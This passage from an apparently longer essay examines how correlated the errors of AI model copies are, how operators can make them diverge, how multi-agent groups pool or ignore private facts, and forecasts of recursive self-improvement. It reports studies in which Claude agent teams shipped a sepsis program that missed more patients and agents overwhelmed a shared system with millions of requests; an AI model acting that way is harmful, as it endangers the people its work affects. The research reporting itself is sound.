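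Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had models choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between copies of the same model averaged 0.68 across four model families. With one Llama model, increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 raised the effective number of copies only from 1.41 to 1.48. These questions may exaggerate how alike copies think, because many misconceptions are widespread online and so appear in every model's training data.

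Both experiments used small or medium-sized open models, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning. Copies of a leading model that can work for hours, look things up and check their answers would correct many such mistakes. It is less clear whether their remaining mistakes would be any less alike.

### Different models

An operator could get more variety by using models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more, using the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

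Agreeing on wrong answers more often than chance is only weak evidence that models think alike, because test writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others, and people would probably agree on those too. But some pairs' wrong answers were very similar. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

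Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One possible reason is that better models make fewer careless errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors comes from trick questions or faulty answer keys. When the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

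More recent models still make similar errors, though far from identical ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average error correlations of 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one, using 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different companies. In a larger comparison, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%, so measuring models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail on the same problem.

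Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge what follows from a short text. Together, the nine were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent voters, depending on the test. When all nine agreed in the main test, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters on the same questions. This comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make is counted as correct.

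The measured correlations, and the most that any number of copies or models could be worth at each level, are:

| Task | ρ, copies of one model | Ceiling | ρ, different models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.68 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Maths and general knowledge | not measured | | 0.38–0.46 | 2.2–2.6 |
| Judging what follows from a text | not measured | | 0.33–0.39 | 2.6–3.0 |

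In the two experiments that measured both, replacing copies with different models raised the ceiling by at most one independent answer.

How alike two models are also depends heavily on the task. In Kohli's main test, the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, with a correlation of 0.60. On a different set of 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90 with each other.

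How errors are measured can matter just as much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error on an event includes the same outcome, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models think alike.

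### Ideas and metaphors

Many problems, such as suggesting research directions, have no single right answer. For these, the useful measure is how many different ideas the copies produce. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They scored the similarity of the answers using software that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

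In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two visible groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this request with 15 newer models and had another AI label the metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. No other metaphor formed a large group, but 36 less common ones appeared, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Much of this variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one answer. Of the answers with only one metaphor, 85% used a river.

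Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. Two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a language and a style. But pairs of answers in the original experiment exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so some of the sameness is real. Neither experiment included a human comparison, and people may also give similar answers, since they have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot with paid participants, but suspected that most of the answers came from AI.

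### Similar internal representations

Some researchers have looked for the cause of this likeness inside the models. Before a model answers, it converts its input into long lists of numbers called representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that these representations become more alike as models improve because the models are all learning about the same world.

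Because each model arranges the numbers differently, researchers compare two models by giving them the same inputs and checking whether inputs that one model places close together, such as "violin" and "cello", are also close together in the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that these neighbourhoods converge, but that most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared after correcting for model size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that the overall layout also converges when the comparison is based on which items are related, not exactly how far apart they are.

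*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) proposes that models become alike because different texts have the same deeper structure. The theory is based on artificial languages that have the same high-level grammar but different low-level rules, and its predictions roughly match measurements on real language models.

Models can represent their input in similar ways and still reason differently about it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights and found that they processed the input similarly but differed in how they got from there to a decision. Part of the similarity came from the standard design of language models, since untrained models scored even higher than trained ones on one common measure of it. Copies of one model lack this variety in reasoning when given the same text, because they compute practically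 the same numbers at every stage.

### Making copies differ without changing the weights

An operator can make copies diverge through random sampling, different instructions, different inputs or separate work. The experiments on these methods used different models and tasks, so ranking the methods by strength is partly guesswork. Random sampling probably does the least to remove the errors that copies share.

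Operators can increase the randomness by raising a setting called temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 for a small Llama model, the error correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54, and accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. At 1.5, the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy had dropped from 71% to 62%.

Extra randomness can lower the correlation between copies without improving their combined answer, because it gives each copy new errors and leaves the shared errors in place. If ten scales all read two kilograms too high, making each one wobble will reduce the correlation between their readings, but the average will still be two kilograms too high. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that higher temperatures changed the error of a team's average by about 1% at most. Sampling changes the wording of nearly every answer, but it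 changes the answer itself mainly when the model gives similar probabilities to different answers.

Assigning copies different roles can also make their errors less alike, not just their wording. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic and subject expert. The correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, which raised the effective number of independent copies from about 1.6 to 2 without reducing accuracy. Giving the copies different temperatures reduced the correlation about as much, to 0.45, but lowered accuracy by 4.4%.

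Assigning roles has less effect on the number of ideas. In the metaphor experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images. One measure of the variety in each model's texts rose by two thirds. Among answers that the labelling AI could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

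Slight changes to the instructions may have no effect. When Kohli reworded the question for the nine models, their effective number hardly changed. Telling them to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Distinct personas can make copies differ more, but a thousand personas would probably give far fewer than a thousand viewpoints. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), copies with varied personas produced less similar work than copies with the same persona, but the overlap grew with the number of agents in both cases.

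Different inputs can change a copy's errors on many questions at once. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. There was no such pattern when the model answered each question independently, but one appeared when all the questions in a run came with the same worked examples. The examples evidently affected many answers at once, so copies that see different examples may make different mistakes.

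The prompt often has little effect compared with what the copies share. When some of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models answered under two versions of the prompt, the resulting differences between runs accounted for at most 11% of the variation in errors. Rewording the task gives a copy no new facts, but giving it documents can supply them. If the copies are estimating how many piano tuners a city has, one that has read the city's register of tuners will no longer make the error that all the others make.

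These influences combine when copies work separately for a long time, because everything a copy does becomes part of its input. Suppose a task involves 50 decisions, and at each one a copy has a 90% chance of choosing the model's most likely option. Only about one copy in 200 will choose that option every time, so nearly every copy will end up with a different history. Any two copies will still make the same choice at more than 80% of the decisions on average, but their results can vary a great deal, as they did for the Qwen agents that worked alone on Wang and colleagues' network task.

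Communication can undo this divergence. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the effective-number formula to teams of communicating agents, which tend to conform to each other's answers. An operator who wants different approaches therefore has a reason to keep some copies apart for a while, as OpenAI did with its groups on the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Changing the weights

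Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can change what a copy knows and how it judges the same evidence. In Hao and Ho's experiments, narrow training about what "I" refers to changed some of a model's choices by about 50 percentage points.

Training can also make copies more alike. Most developers use preference training, which makes a model more likely to give answers like those that people or another model preferred when comparing pairs. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the Tulu 3 model from before and after this stage. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. Preference training concentrates a model's probability on its most likely answers, so copies that sample from it agree more often. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a developer who skipped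 it to keep the variety would lose some accuracy.

Continued learning could make copies diverge the most. If each copy kept updating its weights as it worked, a copy that spent a year on genetics and one that spent it on tax law would develop different knowledge, habits and blind spots. But each might also lose some of what it knew. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums that involved adding 1, then sums that involved adding 2. As it learned the new sums, it began to get the old ones wrong. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but this makes training more expensive.

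Separate weights also take more memory to run. In Epoch AI's example of Kimi K2.6, one 500-gigabyte set of weights can serve every copy on a rack. A thousand fully retrained versions would need 500 terabytes. Developers can avoid most of this extra memory by training a small add-on for each version and leaving the main weights as they are, though a small add-on can usually change the model less than full retraining can.

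### Merging copies again

The simplest way to combine two tuned copies is to average their weights. Suppose a weight starts at 10, and training in genetics raises it to 12 in one copy while training in tax law lowers it to 8 in the other. The average is 10, so the merged model loses both changes. If only the genetics training changes the weight, the average is 11, which keeps half of that change.

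Averaging can work well when the copies have learned similar things. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of models tuned from one starting model for the same task, with different settings. The result, which they called a model soup, was often more accurate than the best single version and took no more compute to run.

Combining different skills is harder. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues isolated what each copy had learned by subtracting the original model's weights from the copy's, then added several of these differences to the original model. The combined model kept much of each skill but usually did worse on each task than the copy trained for that task alone. In 2023 Prateek Yadav and colleagues traced much of this loss to copies changing the same weight in opposite directions, and to many small changes that didn't matter for one task but interfered with another.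 Their method drops the small changes and, for each weight, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. This reduces the interference but discards some of what the copies learned.

Models trained separately from the start are much harder to average. One model may recognise French in its first internal unit and computer code in its second, while another does the reverse. Each model works well, but in their average, each unit responds weakly to both French and code. Copies of one model can gradually develop the same problem if they are trained separately for long enough.

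Copies can stay alike if they often merge what they learn. In large training runs, thousands of chips already process different examples while the software regularly combines their changes into one set of weights. In the AI-run firm that Dwarkesh Patel imagines, working copies would do something similar by sending what they learned back to a central model. If every copy then received the updated weights, each would benefit from the others' experience, but their weights would be identical again, so the firm would have to balance shared learning against variety.

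### Too alike, or more varied than people?

Some expect copies to remain too alike to replace a varied human team. *Scaling Sameness*, from Australia's Gradient Institute, applies this to organisations that use several agents to check each other's work. If the agents share a blind spot, they will all make the same mistake, and the organisation will take their agreement as confirmation. The institute recommends treating unanimity in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign, and including human reviewers or checks based on fixed rules.

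Models might instead become more varied than people, because they are easier to alter than brains. A developer can change the text a model learns from, which answers its training rewards and what character it plays, then compare the results within weeks. Nobody can repeat a child's upbringing with such changes to see how the child would turn out. Developers can also try entirely new designs, while people all have roughly the same kind of brain.

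The measurements so far fit the first expectation better, but they describe models trained on similar text, with similar methods, for similar customers. A company that sells an assistant has little reason to pay for variety because it wants the assistant to be equally reliable for everyone, but a company that runs a thousand copies on its own research has more reason.

Human teams also set a lower standard than people may assume. If human forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, as Spiro's source suggests, even an unlimited crowd is worth only three to ten independent people. A company might try to match such a crowd by tuning fifty versions of its model and running twenty copies of each. If the versions' errors were as correlated as those of rival companies' models are now, at about 0.4, the whole group would be worth at most 2.5 independent copies. For the group to be worth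 five, the correlation would have to fall to about 0.2 without the versions becoming less accurate.

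## Do groups of copies make use of their differences?

Differences between copies help only if the group uses them. Sometimes this is automatic, because averaging several estimates cancels some of their errors. More often, one copy has noticed something important, and the others have to hear about it, believe it and act on it.

### What variety is worth in an average

Suppose that several copies estimate a quantity whose true value is *t*. Let *x* be one copy's estimate and *m* the average of all the estimates. Each copy's error has two parts:

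- *x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring both sides gives:

- (*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)²

Now average this over all the copies. The middle term disappears, because distances above and below an average always cancel. Rearranging the rest gives:

- group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the estimates

The spread is the average of (*x* − *m*)², where *x* is each copy's estimate and *m* is the group's estimate, the mean of all the copies' estimates. If two copies estimate 40 and 60 and the truth is 55, their squared errors are 225 and 25, which average 125. Each estimate is 10 away from the group's estimate of 50, so the spread is 100 and the group's squared error is 125 − 100 = 25. If both copies estimate 40, the spread is 0 and the group's squared error is 225.

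The social scientist Scott Page calls this identity the "diversity prediction theorem" and has used it to argue for varied teams. But changing an estimate usually changes both the average individual error and the spread. If one of the two copies that said 40 says 30 instead, the spread rises from 0 to 25, but the average individual error rises from 225 to 425, so the group's error rises from 225 to 400. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that ability and diversity play unequal roles. A group is always right if all its members are exactly right, but no amount of spread guarantees a good average. The identity also explains why higher temperatures did so little for Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams. Random noise raises the average individual error and the spread by nearly the same amount, so the group's error hardly changes.

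### Hong and Page's theorem

Many problems call for a search rather than an estimate. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page simulated agents searching for the highest of 2,000 random values between 0 and 100, arranged in a circle. Each agent searches using three jump lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries each jump in turn, moves whenever a jump leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. In a group, each agent starts where the last one stopped, and they take turns until none can find a higher value.

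With jumps of up to 12 points, there are 1,320 possible rules. In one run, the ten best agents averaged 87.1 working alone, and ten random agents averaged 85.6. Working as groups, the best ten reached 93.2 and the random ten reached 94.7. The best agents had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* describes a replication in which random groups won 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

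Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four main assumptions:

- no agent ever makes a solution worse
- no agent finds the best solution from every starting point
- from any solution short of the best, at least one kind of agent can find an improvement
- one kind of agent is better on average than all the others

Another assumption is that a group gets stuck only where every member is stuck. Under these conditions, a large enough random group will do better than an equally large group of the best performers, if the best performers come from a large enough pool.

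A small example from Romaniega shows how this works. Four solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, and three agents move between them as follows:

| Starting from | Agent 1 reaches | Agent 2 reaches | Agent 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | *d* | *d* | *d* |

If every starting point is equally likely, agent 1 averages 0.75 and the others about 0.69. Adding copies of agent 1 changes nothing, because they all get stuck at *b*. But agents 2 and 3 together can get from *a* to *b* to *c*, which raises their average to 0.81, so these two weaker agents do better than any number of copies of the best one. All three together always reach *d*.

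### The critics and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. To be true, it needs the extra assumption that no two solutions have the same value. Suppose there are six kinds of agent, and someone picks fifty agents by rolling a die for each. The group will almost certainly include all six kinds, and by assumption such a group always finds the best solution. If someone instead rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the fifty best agents, they will all be copies of the single best kind, which by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares a group that contains every kind of agent with a group of identical agents.

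Thompson considered this useless as advice on hiring, since no employer can choose among thousands of clones of each applicant. But an AI developer can, and fifty copies of the best available model are very close to Hong and Page's group of the best. Their assumption that extra copies of an agent add nothing fits AI less well. Thompson calls this assumption artificial because it rules out any sensible division of work, and compares it to ten copies of an algorithm all painting the same wall of a house. Real copies avoid this if the operator numbers them so that each takes a different part of the work. Random sampling also gives a second copy some chance of getting past the point where the first one stopped.

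Thompson also rejected the simulation as evidence for diversity. When she chose groups that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that randomness explained the result.

Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that Thompson's criticisms were "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but that her discussion of randomness was valuable. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019 and argued that the dispute depends on how we measure diversity. Hong and Page's measure treats the rules (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both try the same three jumps. A group that scores highly on this measure may therefore search no more widely than a random one.

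Grim, Singer and colleagues got a more damaging result in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few* by varying the circle itself. In the original simulation, every point has an unrelated random value, so an agent that does best on one circle has no advantage on the next, which is hardly what people mean by expertise. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points more alike, the random groups' advantage shrank, and once only about every fifth point had its own random value, the best agents won. A wider choice of jumps could restore the random groups' lead. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

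### Will breakthroughs come from varied groups?

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that deep intellectual breakthroughs will come from varied groups of AI agents rather than a single superintelligent one. They expect such groups to consider more hypotheses and take longer to abandon unpopular ones. Some members can also take risks while others stay close to the evidence, which is hard for one researcher to do.

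Their best example is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. Early studies seemed to favour excess acid over bacteria, and an influential one in 1954 appeared to rule bacteria out. Research on the bacterial explanation nearly stopped, but a few people continued, and in 1984 they published decisive evidence for it.

Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a theorem by Hong and Page, which they say proves that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently difficult problems. That claim is too strong, as Singer's own work with Grim suggests. The theorem's assumptions also fit today's models poorly. It assumes that some member of the group can always find an improvement, but all 67 models in Chen's comparison failed on the same 17 maths problems. It also assumes that every agent recognises a better solution when it sees one. The ulcer researchers couldn't do this, or their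 dispute wouldn't have lasted for decades.

The case for keeping unpopular ideas alive has better support, but it doesn't necessarily require different kinds of agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations in which 50 agents, all following the same rule, look for a narrow peak on a landscape. Each agent starts at a random point and moves towards the best result among the agents it can see. The group found the peak in 66% of runs when each agent saw only its two nearest neighbours, and in 50% when each saw four. Groups in which everyone saw everyone did worst. Fast communication drew all the agents to the same mediocre hill. An operator can prevent this among identical copies by limiting who talks to whom. OpenAI did this on Navier–Stokes when it put copies of one model into separate groups and gave some of them opposite goals.

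Singer and Garzino Demo would count random sampling and assigned perspectives as forms of diversity too. They think the deepest form comes from different training data or designs, because a model asked to play devil's advocate against itself has the same gaps in its knowledge as before. The high error correlations between copies support this view. They also expect AI groups to avoid most of the friction that diversity causes among people, often with negligible extra computation. But a group without personal friction can still ignore what one of its members knows.

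### When one agent has the decisive fact

Psychologists have studied this problem since 1985 with tasks called hidden profiles. Every member of a group gets the same facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also gets private facts, which show the right answer when the group combines them. No member knows which facts are private.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school with little privacy. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for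 the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. North Hill is the right choice, but each private fact looks harmless until an agent combines it with another.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with current models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in situations such as hiring, investing or buying property. The evidence all four had supported the wrong option, and only individual agents had the decisive facts. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) says that a few agents or just one held these facts. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 trials for each model and counted how often a majority chose the right option.

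Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents each tossed a coin, the right option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so for most models discussion helped little or not at all.

Part of the problem is that a fact is more likely to come up when more agents know it. If each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a private fact comes up only 30% of the time. Anthropic adds that agents may drop a private fact once the others seem to agree. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 review of many experiments found that human groups also spent much more time on shared facts than on private ones, and solved hidden profiles less often than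 groups in which everyone had all the facts.

People may still be better at it than some models. Li and colleagues gave three of these tasks to both human groups and groups of GPT-4.1 agents:

| Accuracy | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, most of them now old, AI groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven, although the tasks differed between group sizes.

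Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its reasoning ability reliably predicted how well its groups would do, while Anthropic found that more intelligent models did better. Both results could hold if the skill appears only in very capable models. Nobody has explained why Mythos 5 did so well.

Groups do much better when one agent's discovery is useful without anyone else's. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, with a shared forum and an arbiter agent that decided which findings were valid. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. They built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Independent agents assigned to particular parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those parts, and within them the two methods found flaws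 at roughly the same rate per token. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the group searched differently from the independent agents, even though all the agents were copies of one model.

### Debate and conformity

Agents can use each other's knowledge by debating, but when they all have the same evidence, debating before a vote may not improve the result. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents who revise their beliefs after seeing how many of the others chose each answer. If the agents are alike and all see each other's answers, their average belief in the right answer is expected to stay the same from round to round, so it is a martingale. Experiments with groups of five agents fitted this prediction.

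A simplified example shows why voting can be better than discussion. Suppose each of eleven copies is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. If they vote immediately, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If instead each copy repeatedly adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member, they will eventually all agree. The chance that they agree on the right answer equals its share of the first answers, so on average the group is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single copy. An operator can keep the benefit of having eleven opinions by recording every copy's answer before the copies see each other's.

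Real agents also read each other's arguments, and a good argument should persuade more often than a bad one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that starting with more varied answers raises the chance of success, and that debate improves beliefs on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. Suppose six of ten copies are right, and their answers carry one and a half times as much weight as the others. The expected share of right answers then rises from 60% to 69% in one round (9 ÷ 13). If the copies are confident in a shared misconception, the same rule lowers that share.

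Training models to judge the answers they read in a debate may help more. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) does this and shows that the models' beliefs improve from round to round if their judgements tend to favour the truth. Without such training the gains look small, as in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiment, where debate beat voting by only about one percentage point.

Copies can also make the same mistake even when they don't debate, because they react to a situation in the same way. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they sent it requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and over half chose one of the same two kinds of program.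 The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

An agent can also notice a problem and leave it for someone else. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in people who witness an emergency. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of Claude agents.

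In the main test, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore could not meet both goals. In one condition, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager split it into eight parts for eight coders.

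The teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's ability didn't predict how much worse its teams would do than a single agent.

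Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. This doesn't prove that they caused the difference, and the link was much weaker for the recommender. The difference may also be partly because each coder had instructions for only one part of the program, while a single agent had to think about all of it.

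Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out, before the work began, what a safe system had to do.

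### Which remedies bring out hidden facts

Recording independent first answers protects a group whose members have the same evidence, but it can't solve a hidden profile, a task in which the facts needed for the right answer are split among the members. Before any discussion, the agents in Li and colleagues' 65 tasks were right only 8–22% of the time, so a vote would usually have picked a wrong answer. The agents have to exchange facts before they settle on an answer.

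Li and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on 18 tasks:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and an objection to the leading option | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent first posts everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. The secretary helped less because it could summarise only what the others had already mentioned. Asking agents to share all their information also worked less well than having the software post it for them. In a separate test, asking them to share raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 47%.

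Telling one agent in a group to disagree with the others had mixed results. In groups of four GPT-4.1 agents, it raised accuracy from 23% to 49%, but adding more dissenters reduced the gain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lowered accuracy from 89% to 31%, apparently because the dissenter disrupted groups that were already sharing facts well on these tasks.

Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more could make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An agent that trusts every unusual report would do better on hidden profiles but worse on this task. Copies could face the same problem even if none of them lies, because one can still have read a false document.

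Posting everything is also impractical for large groups. Four agents with a few facts each can do it, but a thousand copies would post far more than any of them could read. Asking each copy for only its two most important facts would solve that, but a copy that knows only the height of the river has no reason to think that fact is important. The copies could put everything they find in a searchable database, though one of them would still have to think to search for a dam.

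## How much would a vast number of AI researchers speed up research?

Copies that do AI research can increase their own numbers. If they find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which can then look for the next improvement. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and some people expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves faster and faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

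Forecasts like this depend on how much each additional researcher adds when there are already a great many. Most forecasters estimate this with an equation that economists developed for human scientists.

### The growth equation

Economists wanted to explain why rich countries employ far more scientists than they did in 1950 without getting faster technological progress. Let *S* be the number of researchers and *A* the level of technology. For AI research, *A* can stand for how efficiently algorithms use computation. In the usual model:

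- growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *c* is a constant, λ is the parallel exponent, and the exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the field advances. If β is 0.5 and algorithms have become four times as efficient, the same researchers will improve them at half the earlier percentage rate.

The choice of λ makes an enormous difference when the workforce grows a lot:

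| λ | Speed-up from 1,000 times as many researchers | Increase in researchers needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8× | about 2,200× |
| 0.5 | 32× | 100× |
| 0.7 | 126× | 27× |

At first, the larger workforce would do a year's research in about six and a half weeks if λ is 0.3, and in three days if it is 0.7. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find, unless the workforce kept growing.

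Copies could keep *S* growing, because on a fixed set of chips, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the number of copies. *S* then grows in proportion to *A*, and each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, progress gets 7% faster with every doubling, so the doublings come closer together. If λ is 0.3 instead, progress gets 13% slower each time and the explosion never starts.

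It is hard to tell from past data which case applies. If algorithms improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, then *S*^λ and *A*^β must have grown in step. We can calculate the ratio of λ to β from this, which forecasters call *r*, but not the two exponents separately. A ratio of 1.2 is equally consistent with exponents of 0.6 and 0.5 or with 0.3 and 0.25. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed a λ of 1 for the main calculations in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020).

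The data come from human teams. If copies work together exactly as well as people do, a forecaster needs only the ratio to tell whether an explosion can start. But if people have a λ of 0.6 and copies turn out to have one of 0.3, the same history that seemed to point to an explosion would be compatible with a slowdown.

### What the forecasts assume

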